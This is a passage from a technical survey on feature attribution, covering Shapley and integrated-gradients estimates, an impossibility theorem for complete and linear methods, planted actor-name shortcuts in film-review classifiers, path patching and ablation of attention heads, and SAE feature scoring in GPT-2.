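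The exact Shapley value of a disconnected pixel is zero, because adding the pixel never changes the output, so the error comes from the estimate. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes two common estimators. Shapley sampling adds the features in a random order and records how the output changes with each one, so a disconnected pixel scores zero even after a single order. KernelSHAP fits all the scores together by regression, which could produce the errors Kar and colleagues found, though they don't name their estimator.

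For example, suppose the smoke alarm from the first section has a third detector that isn't wired to it. All three detectors have fired, and in the baseline all three are off. KernelSHAP requires the scores to add up to 1, the rise in output. If it samples only two sets, the first detector alone and the second alone, each gives an output of 1. The best fit then gives each of those detectors a score of 1, and the unwired detector gets −1 to bring the total to 1. If the sample also includes the unwired detector alone, which gives an output of 0, the scores become 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. With all six possible sets (leaving out the empty set and the full one), the scores reach their exact values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

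The trouble arises because the two working detectors have overlapping effects. If every feature added its own amount to the output, a few sets would be enough. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP is exact in that case once the sampled sets are varied enough to determine every score. A network that recognises digits is not additive, and 784 pixels have about $10^{236}$ possible sets, so a million samples cover almost none of them.

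In tests on census, bank and credit data, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the variance of KernelSHAP's estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. At that rate, a hundred times as many samples would cut the typical error to a tenth. But over the same increase, the share of disconnected pixels in the table fell by only about a third, possibly because δ was so small that even a tenth of the original noise often exceeded it.

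Kar and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, which they call abductive: a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output whatever the other pixels are. Dropping any pixel from the set loses the guarantee. A disconnected pixel can never belong to such a set, because dropping it changes nothing. For the three-digit networks, their faster solver took between three and eight minutes on average and returned sets of 98 to 214 pixels. These sets are large, and they don't rank the pixels. Reading a pixel's weights is a quicker way to find out whether it is connected than either method.

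### Whether an unused input can deserve a score

Conditional Shapley values, described in the first section, can credit an input the model doesn't use, even when they are computed exactly. They replace absent features only with values that are likely given the present ones. Researchers also call them observational SHAP, and call the marginal version interventional SHAP. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the two are the same when the features are independent.

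*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with dependent inputs. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The calculation for the input $(1,1)$ is as follows.

| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, no feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
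| Expected output, only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score for $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score for $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

Observational SHAP gives $x_2$ half the credit because $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$. These are exact values, so extra samples won't change them.

Janzing and colleagues consider the observational score a mistake. A program's inputs cause its output, they argue, and to measure the effect of a cause one has to set it by hand and leave the other causes alone. Setting $x_2$ to 1 by hand does nothing to $x_1$, even if the two always match in the data. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ means setting a variable by hand,

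$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T=x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

where $Y$ is the output, $T$ is the set of features being set and $X_{\bar T}$ stands for the rest, drawn from the data without regard to $x_T$. The right-hand side is the interventional value. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world, because it concerns only the numbers that enter the program. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional values, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, were the right quantity from the start, and that attempts to "improve" them by bringing them closer to the observational ones are misguided.

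They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors, and found much smaller errors for interventional SHAP. These experiments add little to the argument. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives as the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model. Observational SHAP matches this formula only if the features are independent, so its errors were bound to be larger when features were correlated.

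On the other side, *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for observational values, objects that interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. In the example, it needs the output at $(0,1)$. We know that output because the formula covers every input, but a trained model has had no examples there, and its output may be arbitrary. According to *shapr*, interventional values can therefore mislead when features depend strongly on each other. (Correlated features can also make the ranking of scores unstable.)

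*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports a compromise from the earlier literature, in which interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values are "true to the data". This seems right, though limited. To find out whether a program uses $x_2$, we need the interventional score of 0. The observational score is useful for predicting the output when only $x_2$ is visible, since learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Likewise, neighbouring pixels in handwriting tend to match, so observational SHAP on the digit networks could correctly give a disconnected pixel a score for what it reveals about a connected one. That score would not mean that the network uses the disconnected pixel.

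### Opposite behaviour, same score

Even if a model uses an input and the interventional SHAP score for that input is exact, the user may be unable to tell from the score what happens when the input changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that has two properties shared by SHAP and integrated gradients (IG).

Completeness, which the first section introduced for IG, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

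$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be a single point or a dataset. Linearity applies to models in which the features don't interact, so that $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires each feature $j$ to get the score it would get if $f_j$ were the entire model.

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score. Take

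$$f(t) = 4t(t-1)$$

at $t=1$ with the baseline 0. The output is 0 at both points, so the score is 0. The function $-f$ also has an output of 0 at both points and also gets a score of 0. But the slope of $f$ at $t=1$ is $+4$ and the slope of $-f$ is $-4$. Raising $t$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the output of the first model by 0.44 and reduces that of the second by 0.44. A model that ignores $t$ altogether gets a score of 0 as well.

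A positive score can also be misleading. The function $3t-2t^2$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $t=1$, so its score is 1. But its slope at $t=1$ is $-1$, so a user who raised $t$ to increase the output further would reduce it.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Here are the scores at $t=1$ for the first pair of functions:

| Baseline | Score for $f$, slope +4 | Score for $-f$, slope −4 |
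|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

A baseline of 0.5 gives scores with the same signs as the slopes, and a baseline of −0.5 gives the opposite signs. As the baseline approaches the input, the score divided by the distance between them approaches the slope. With a baseline of 0.9, it is already 0.36/0.1 = 3.6. Users rarely pick a baseline that close, since the common choices are not selected for their closeness to the input. Sarpong and Commey list these choices as all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, and a reference suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image.

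### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, using only the attribution scores at that input. For instance, the null hypothesis could be that raising feature $j$ increases the output, and the alternative that raising it decreases the output. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models that satisfy that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis among all models that satisfy the alternative.

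The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Then, for any complete and linear method and any test,

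$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and a rule that always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the attribution scores can do better than these.

The proof shows that behaviour near the input and the score can be set independently. Suppose the user cares about changes of up to 0.2 around $t=1$, and the model there is $t-1$, with a slope of 1. Below $t=0.8$, let the graph continue as a straight line with slope $\beta$ down to the baseline at 0. The output at the baseline is $-0.2-0.8\beta$, so by completeness the score is

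$$0 - (-0.2 - 0.8\beta) = 0.2 + 0.8\beta$$

With $\beta=-0.25$ the score is 0, with $\beta=6$ it is 5, and with $\beta=-1.5$ it is −1. The model is the same between 0.8 and 1.2 in all three cases. Linearity extends this to many features, because one can build the model as a sum of single-feature functions and adjust each one separately.

One can construct two models that both receive an attribution score of 0, one that increases near the input and one that decreases. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability $q$ after seeing this score, the specificity is at most $1-q$ and the sensitivity is at most $q$.

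The theorem shows that a score can be misleading, but not how often this happens. Bilodeau and colleagues study the frequency in a much simpler set of models, $ax^n-x$, where they draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and explain the output at $x=1$. If the baseline has mean zero and the mean of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, let $n=2$ and let the baseline be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws.

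### Tests on eight datasets

Training might tend to produce models with informative scores, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network.

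The researchers tested each attribution method on two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature, as it might be to a watermark on an X-ray. To get the right answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, shifted the feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on every copy. They compared these answers with the ones a user would infer from the attribution scores at 40 cut-offs.

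SHAP and IG came close to random guessing in almost every case. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, the average of the rescaled tabular data, than with each feature at its minimum, but it was often near chance with both. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

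The tabular results are more informative than the image results. Most of the tabular datasets have around ten features, and so about a thousand possible feature sets, of which the researchers sampled 500 for each SHAP estimate. The kind of estimation error that affected the spiking networks is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. For images, the researchers tested ten individual pixels at a time, but the SHAP software blocked out whole groups of pixels. The resulting scores give little information about any single pixel, and few users would ask about one.

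People rely on such scores in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' overall survival. The theorem shows that the values could not establish this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose to remedy this by defining the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. For example, one can check whether raising $t$ from 1 to 1.1 increases $4t(t-1)$ by computing both outputs.

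If the change of interest could happen anywhere in a range, the number of runs depends on how abruptly the output can vary. Suppose it never changes faster than $L$ times the input. A peak of height $\varepsilon$ must then be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, unless it sits at the edge of the range. If the range has width $\delta$ and the user tries $n$ random points, the chance of hitting the peak is at least

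$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L=1$, a peak of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each point has a 40% chance of detecting the peak, and five points detect it 92% of the time. The test also never gives a false positive, because varying a feature that has no effect doesn't change the output.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a small classifier, but testing every group of pixels in an image is not. The method also has to start from a question about particular features. Someone who doesn't know which features to suspect can still use attribution to list candidates, provided they test them afterwards.

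### What the scores can still support

The theorem covers the worst case over a rich set of models when the user has only the scores at one input. Relaxing either condition can make attribution informative again.

For very small changes, the plain gradient is enough. It is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it distinguishes $f$ from $-f$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently small neighbourhood, a gradient-based test can separate models that barely respond to a feature from models that clearly do, with specificity and sensitivity of 1. SHAP and IG still fail at this task. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too, as it did for the smoke alarm.

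Knowing the form of the model also helps. In a linear model, interventional SHAP equals the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so a user who knows a nonzero distance can work out the weight. If a user knows that a model has the form $a\,t(t-1)$, the score at $t=1$ with a baseline of 0.5 is $a/4$, so the user can work out $a$ and therefore the whole function. With a baseline of 0, the score is 0 for every $a$, so knowing the form only helps with a suitable baseline.

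*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for methods that score groups instead of single features. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as averages, which summarise a complicated object and mean something only once someone has argued how they relate to the question. That argument exists in the linear case, but Bilodeau and colleagues have shown that for neural networks in general it can't rest on completeness and linearity.

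Scores at many inputs give more information than a score at one. In the one-feature example, the score at any $t$ with the baseline 0 is $f(t)$, so a user who collects scores along the whole range recovers the function. Analysts also commonly combine scores across a dataset, averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values and dropping the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this practice, as usually done, is unsafe. They construct a function on ring-shaped data that depends on the first feature, yet the interventional SHAP value of that feature is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where they could choose outputs that cancel the feature's effect.

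Their solution is to compute the scores off the ring as well. The analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, which produces every combination of feature values, then runs SHAP on the shuffled data. If a feature scores zero at all of these combinations, the model does not depend on it at any of them. The guarantee is weaker when the average score is small but not zero. If the output is between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average absolute score is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and an average score of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. A function that always outputs 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound is useless once the average score reaches 0.0025.

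A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its estimates are far from the true Shapley values. These guarantees average the error over the shuffled data, which includes the unrealistic combinations that *shapr* criticizes. A feature that matters only at those combinations will keep a high score, so the analyst will retain it even though it could have been removed.

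## Actor names as shortcuts in film reviews

A sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative. A developer who suspects that it reacts to actors' names could check the attribution scores for those names, but the methods may disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a review in which, for the same model, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of all from one gradient method, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients (IG).

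Nobody knew whether that model used the name, so nobody could tell which score was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They confirm that the trained model uses the cue, then check whether each explanation includes it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and applied both input attribution and mechanism discovery to a classifier trained on them.

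### The earlier test with invented tokens

The test by Bastings and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers only input attribution on two older kinds of model, BERT and a BiLSTM. They invented two tokens, #0 and #1, that were absent from the original data. In the simplest version, the token predicts the label. In the ordered-pair version, both tokens appear and whichever comes first predicts the label. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with such examples and trained one model on the mixture and another on the original data. On a test set where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the first model was right nearly every time and the second was right 50% of the time, so the first had to be using the tokens. As Sarpong and Commey note, people's opinions about which words matter can't provide this kind of ground truth.

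The table gives the share of planted tokens in film reviews that each method ranked first for the single cue or in the top two for the pair.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
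| IG, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For the single token in BERT, changing only the baseline moves integrated gradients from 0.28 to 0.99. The gradient was the best method for BERT, but on the BiLSTM it found only about half of the tokens in each pair. Its results also depend on how each token's gradient vector is reduced to one score, which a report could easily omit. On the single token in BERT, using the vector's length gave 0.99, while averaging its entries gave 0.41, probably because positive and negative entries cancel.

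Each result comes from a single trained model, and training can also affect how correct the explanations are. *GECOBench* (2024) tested explanations of BERT on a benchmark of sentences with controlled gender words. It found that they were more correct when training also adjusted the embedding layers, even among models that performed equally well.

### Seventy-two reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues used real names instead of invented tokens. They trained GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, to classify film reviews. One actor's name went with positive reviews and another's with negative ones, and they called the two the Good actor and the Bad actor. The training set had 24,862 reviews, of which 72, or about 0.3%, contained a shortcut. (The paper prints 0.03%, apparently a slip.)

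When an actor's name appeared in a review with the opposite sentiment to the one associated with that name, the classifier's accuracy fell by 33 points. This drop shows that the classifier relies on the names, so explanations from both input attribution and mechanism discovery can be checked against that fact.

### Following a name through the network

Activation patching lets everything after the patched activation react, so it measures a part's total effect. Suppose head A lowers the score for "positive" by 1 directly, and also alters the input to a later head B, which lowers the score by another 2. Patching A gives an effect of 3, with no sign that most of it went through B. Path patching separates the two routes by letting a change travel along one connection at a time:

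1. Take two versions of a review that differ only in the actor's name, one with the planted name and one with another name.
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Pick a sender, such as head A, and a receiver, such as head B or the output.
4. Run the first version again with the sender's activation from the second. Hold the other parts at their saved values, so that the change reaches the receiver only directly, and save what the receiver now computes.
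5. Insert that value into an otherwise normal run on the first version, and measure how far the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" moves.
6. Repeat for every sender, then treat the strongest senders as receivers and look for the parts that feed them.

In the example, this gives 1 for the path from A to the output and 2 for the path through B.

In the film classifier, head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, both counted from zero) had the strongest direct effect on the output, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 had weaker effects. The next round of patching traced their input to early MLP layers. Since an MLP works on each token position separately, those layers probably turn the name into a signal for one label, and the late heads carry that signal to the end of the review, where the classifier produces its answer.

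Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision that bypasses the context. GPT-2's architecture partly supports this description. Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the signal at the name can't depend on later words. But those words can still change how much a head attends to the name, and they can add evidence.

Restoring only the circuit's activations brought back 57% of the name's effect in one condition and 69% in the other. The circuit is therefore a large part of the mechanism, but the rest of the effect depends on something outside it. The most important heads differed between trained models and between actors, so an engineer who retrains the classifier has to repeat the search.

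### Token scores from inside the model

Eshuijs and colleagues then used the heads they had found to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). A head's output at the final position $n$ is a weighted sum with one term for each token position. HTA scores a token by how far its term pushes the classifier towards one label or the other. For a single head, leaving out a rescaling step, this is

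$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = A_{n,i}\,\big(W_O W_V x_i\big)\cdot\big(u_{\text{pos}}-u_{\text{neg}}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ when it enters the head's layer, and $A_{n,i}$ is the attention weight from the final position to position $i$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned weights, and $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the directions that raise the scores for the two labels. If a name has an attention weight of 0.6 and its term has a strength of 5 toward "negative", its score is −3.

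HTA is part input attribution and part mechanism discovery. It scores every token, as LIME and IG do, but someone must first use interventions to find the heads it relies on.

The researchers compared how well the three methods detected shortcuts. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen non-shortcut. LIME matched HTA on this measure and IG did worse. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a perfect 1 whether every shortcut scores 0.9 and everything else 0.1, or every shortcut scores 0.11 and everything else 0.10. HTA separated the scores more widely than LIME did. A wide gap helps a user who has to choose a cut-off without knowing which tokens are shortcuts, because a little noise can reverse the order of scores that are close together.

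HTA had an advantage in this comparison because the patching that selected its heads used shortcuts the researchers already knew. LIME requires neither known shortcuts nor access to the network's internals, but it needs many runs per review. In the earlier test on BERT, its score for ordered pairs in film reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000. HTA needs only one run per review once the heads are known.

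HTA and LIME thus largely agree about the planted names, but IG's weaker result conflicts with theirs. A reader who concludes from a low IG score that a planted name doesn't matter is wrong, because changing the name changes the output.

### The review with a rating of 4/10

The methods also gave different results for a review containing the rating "4/10". HTA's top token was "10", LIME's was "vampire" and IG's was "annoy". Nobody planted a cue in this review, so the correct answer is unknown, but the rating is a plausible shortcut. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a review when it contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

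Even so, "10" is a strange token to single out, since it also occurs in "9/10" and the 4 makes the rating poor. HTA probably singles it out because earlier layers have already moved information between positions, so the vector at "10" can hold the whole rating by the time the late heads act. HTA credits the position a head reads from, whereas LIME and IG vary the input and so credit the word where the information entered, whatever positions it passed through later.

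LIME could also underestimate the rating's influence because other text in the review carries the same information. Deleting "10" leaves "4/" and every other complaint in place, so the output may barely change. The simplest check is to change the 4 to a 9 and run the classifier again.

The movement of information is a more serious problem at the end of a text, and Eshuijs and colleagues list it as a limitation of HTA. The final token can gather the content of the whole sentence. If the heads then attend to that token, HTA credits it, even if it is only a full stop. This correctly identifies where the heads get their information, but it does not mean that the classifier bases its prediction on punctuation.

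### Cues that no one planted

A drawback of planted shortcuts is that the researcher already knows them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for natural ones. A language model proposes cues, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text, and statistical tests keep the cues associated with a label in the training data. Another language model then edits each remaining cue out of real examples while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the cue.

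They tried this on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Geiger and colleagues also used. Of ten cues that passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. A cue can therefore be common in the training data and still be a wrong explanation of the model.

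On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava could test eight word cues, and their edits confirmed none of them. The average probability shifted by only 0.7 percentage points. They consider this the right result, since a sentiment classifier should respond to words of praise and complaint. But their edits preserve the review's sentiment, so the classifier still has other words that express the same sentiment. The result shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, not that it ignores them. An actor's name is easier to test because changing it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

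Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, removed all the cues by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models performed at chance. Over many examples, an unbiased method should give each position the top score equally often. Instead, the six attribution methods favored certain positions and tokens more than chance could explain. For sequences of full stops and commas in BERT, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for IG.

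This seems at odds with the earlier test, in which the gradient was the best method for BERT. The two results are compatible if a strong cue outweighs the gradient's bias toward certain positions. When there is no strong cue, some token still ranks first, possibly only because of its position. A top score is therefore poor evidence that a shortcut exists. Two standard measures of faithfulness, which record the change in probability when the top token or everything around it is removed, were close to zero for all the methods, so they didn't reveal the problem either.

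Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for token type. However, siding with the majority on the invented tokens in BERT would have meant rejecting the results of the gradient method, which was right more often than LIME or IG.

Researchers have since tested planted cues in models that combine text with images. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much a prediction relies on the text and on the image, and flags unusual patterns of reliance. It flagged every planted image cue it evaluated, including a hospital mark on medical images, and 73.8% of the text cues. It raised no false alarms, but each group began with only 10 or 15 inputs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be well above zero.

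### SHAP and patching on "so" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, applied SHAP and activation patching to the same language models, versions of LLaMA and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The right word is "able" in "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", but "unable" if "yet" replaces "so". A negative verb phrase reverses the answers, so the right word is "unable" in "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team".

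SHAP assigned "so" and "yet" a strong influence on the answer, in a direction that depended on the verb. The patching results were consistent with this. In the early to middle layers, copying the attention output at the "so" or "yet" token from the opposite sentence could flip the answer. The researchers report no conflict between the two methods.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhattacharyya and Wein used the SHAP results to decide where to patch. Also, when two prompts differ only in whether they use "so" or "yet", the whole difference enters the network at that token. Swapping all the activations at that position in an early enough layer would therefore have to affect the answer, regardless of the SHAP results. An independent comparison would patch every position and then check whether the ranking of positions by effect matched SHAP's.

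Patching added information about depth. In the higher layers, swaps at "so" or "yet" no longer flipped the answer. At the last token of the prompt, swapping the full layer output had little effect in the lower layers and began to flip the answer around layer 15. The researchers chose this token because earlier work suggested that sentence-level meaning collects there. The token is the same in both prompts, so the swap must transfer information gathered from earlier words. A low SHAP score for a word and a large patching effect at its position can therefore both be correct, for the same reason that HTA can assign importance to a full stop.

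### Switching off the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then used their circuit to repair the model. Ablating the shortcut heads reduced the accuracy drop caused by the names from 30 points to an average of 6. Nearly all of the remaining drop came from the Good actor in negative reviews, where it was still 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the Bad actor in positive reviews. The repair therefore only partly removed the Good actor shortcut, perhaps because its signal also takes other routes or because backup heads take over. The improvement is still good evidence that the heads matter to the behaviour, since a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have produced it.

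Ablation doesn't always work so well. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a published method for finding the attention heads behind social bias, using Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method scores heads separately on fair and unfair responses and selects those that rank high only for the unfair ones. Switching these heads off did not reduce unfairness in any valid run. Alam excluded one run in which the measured rate fell by 12.7 points, because 31% of the answers could no longer be classified. The test could detect an effect, because switching off heads selected in the same way for fair responses made the models refuse less often.

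Alam first suspected that the head scores measured response length, because their ranking in Qwen had a correlation of −0.95 with a ranking by length alone. To check, Alam asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief answers, so the length explanation failed.

Much of the difference may come from how each study chose its heads. Alam used a score associated with a label, while Eshuijs and colleagues changed a name and selected the heads that carried the effect of the change. Social bias in free-form answers may also be spread more widely through a network than two planted names are. A developer who claims to have repaired a model by ablation should compare the result with many random sets of heads from the same layers. In Alam's tests on Qwen, such sets gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%,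 compared with 76% without ablation, so a comparison with one random set could have supported almost any conclusion.

For the film classifier, LIME could identify the cue without access to the network's internals, and an auditor could confirm it by swapping names. Patching showed how the name reached the output and which heads to switch off, so the repair needed no retraining. Identifying the cue can also guide retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the cues they had confirmed, and its accuracy rose by 12.6 points on a test designed so that such shortcuts fail.

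## Scoring a language model's internal parts by gradient and by intervention

Attribution methods can score a network's internal parts as well as its inputs, and researchers can then check a part's score by intervening on that part. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The scores from three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly predicted the effects of the interventions.

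### Three methods and one probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represented the activation after layer 7 as 32,768 features. They recorded these features at the last token of each sentence and trained two probes to predict the label from them. A linear probe reached 76% accuracy. A small neural network reached 74% using only 116 features, each active in at least 5% of sentences and with a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

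SHAP, integrated gradients (IG) and gradient × input then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's output. Gradient × input, the simplest of these, multiplies the feature's difference from the baseline by the gradient at the input, without averaging along a path. The researchers averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences to get an overall score.

For the interventions, they changed one feature at a time, used the SAE's decoder to turn the features back into an activation, and let GPT-2 finish its computation. Ablation set the feature to zero, and steering added an amount proportional to the feature's usual size. They measured the effect as the change in the difference between GPT-2's scores (logits) for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The comparison run also went through the SAE, but without the edit, so the SAE's reconstruction error didn't count as an effect.

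The table gives rank correlations, over all 116 features, between the scores for the neural probe and the effects of steering at the last token. Importance compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and direction also takes their signs into account.

| Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| IG | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The rankings from SHAP and gradient × input correlated at 0.42, those from SHAP and IG at 0.62, and those from IG and gradient × input at 0.80. After correction for the number of tests, only the importance results for SHAP and IG were statistically significant.

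With the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. The paper's results table counts four significant tests out of eight for this probe, but that counts one result three times. There are four distinct tests and two significant results, which is the count Xie and Al-Moubayed use in their discussion. Both results remain significant without the duplicates. One is the importance of the shared score, at 0.26. The other is the direction of the bare probe weights, at 0.41.

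The weights predict direction but the scores, which contain the weights, do not (−0.05), probably because the scores are averaged. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 scored sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52 scores −0.04, but another background sample could just as easily give it +0.04.

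Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, their direction correlation with ablation effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. They ranked importance no better, and much worse for the neural probe (0.08 against 0.37). Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests. That seems right, although averaging only over sentences in which the feature is active could probably recover much of the lost direction.

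### Explaining the probe or the language model

All these scores explain a probe, whereas the ablation effects are measured on GPT-2's own output. Suppose feature A carries sentiment but no later layer of GPT-2 uses it, while feature B affects GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful" but adds no information useful to the probe. SHAP will correctly rank A first for the probe, and ablation will correctly rank B first for GPT-2's output.

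Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test the scores against the language model. A weak correlation therefore can't show that SHAP explained the probe badly, because SHAP is exact for a linear probe. Setting a feature to zero changes the probe's output by $-w_j x_j$, so effects measured on the probe would perfectly match SHAP scores computed with a baseline of zero. The gap must come from the change of target from the probe to the language model, the averaging and the baseline.

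The correlation can be much higher when the scores and effects share a target. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also scored SAE features in GPT-2 Small, but used gradients of the language model's own output. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers, the correlation with exact patching was at least 0.9996. Their experiment also used a different task, layers and SAE, and they report ordinary correlation, which a few large effects can dominate. Still, the difference in correlation is so large that the mismatch of targets probably explains a good part of it. A direct test would apply SHAP, IG and gradient × input to the gap between "wonderful" and "awful", using the same SAE and sentences as before.

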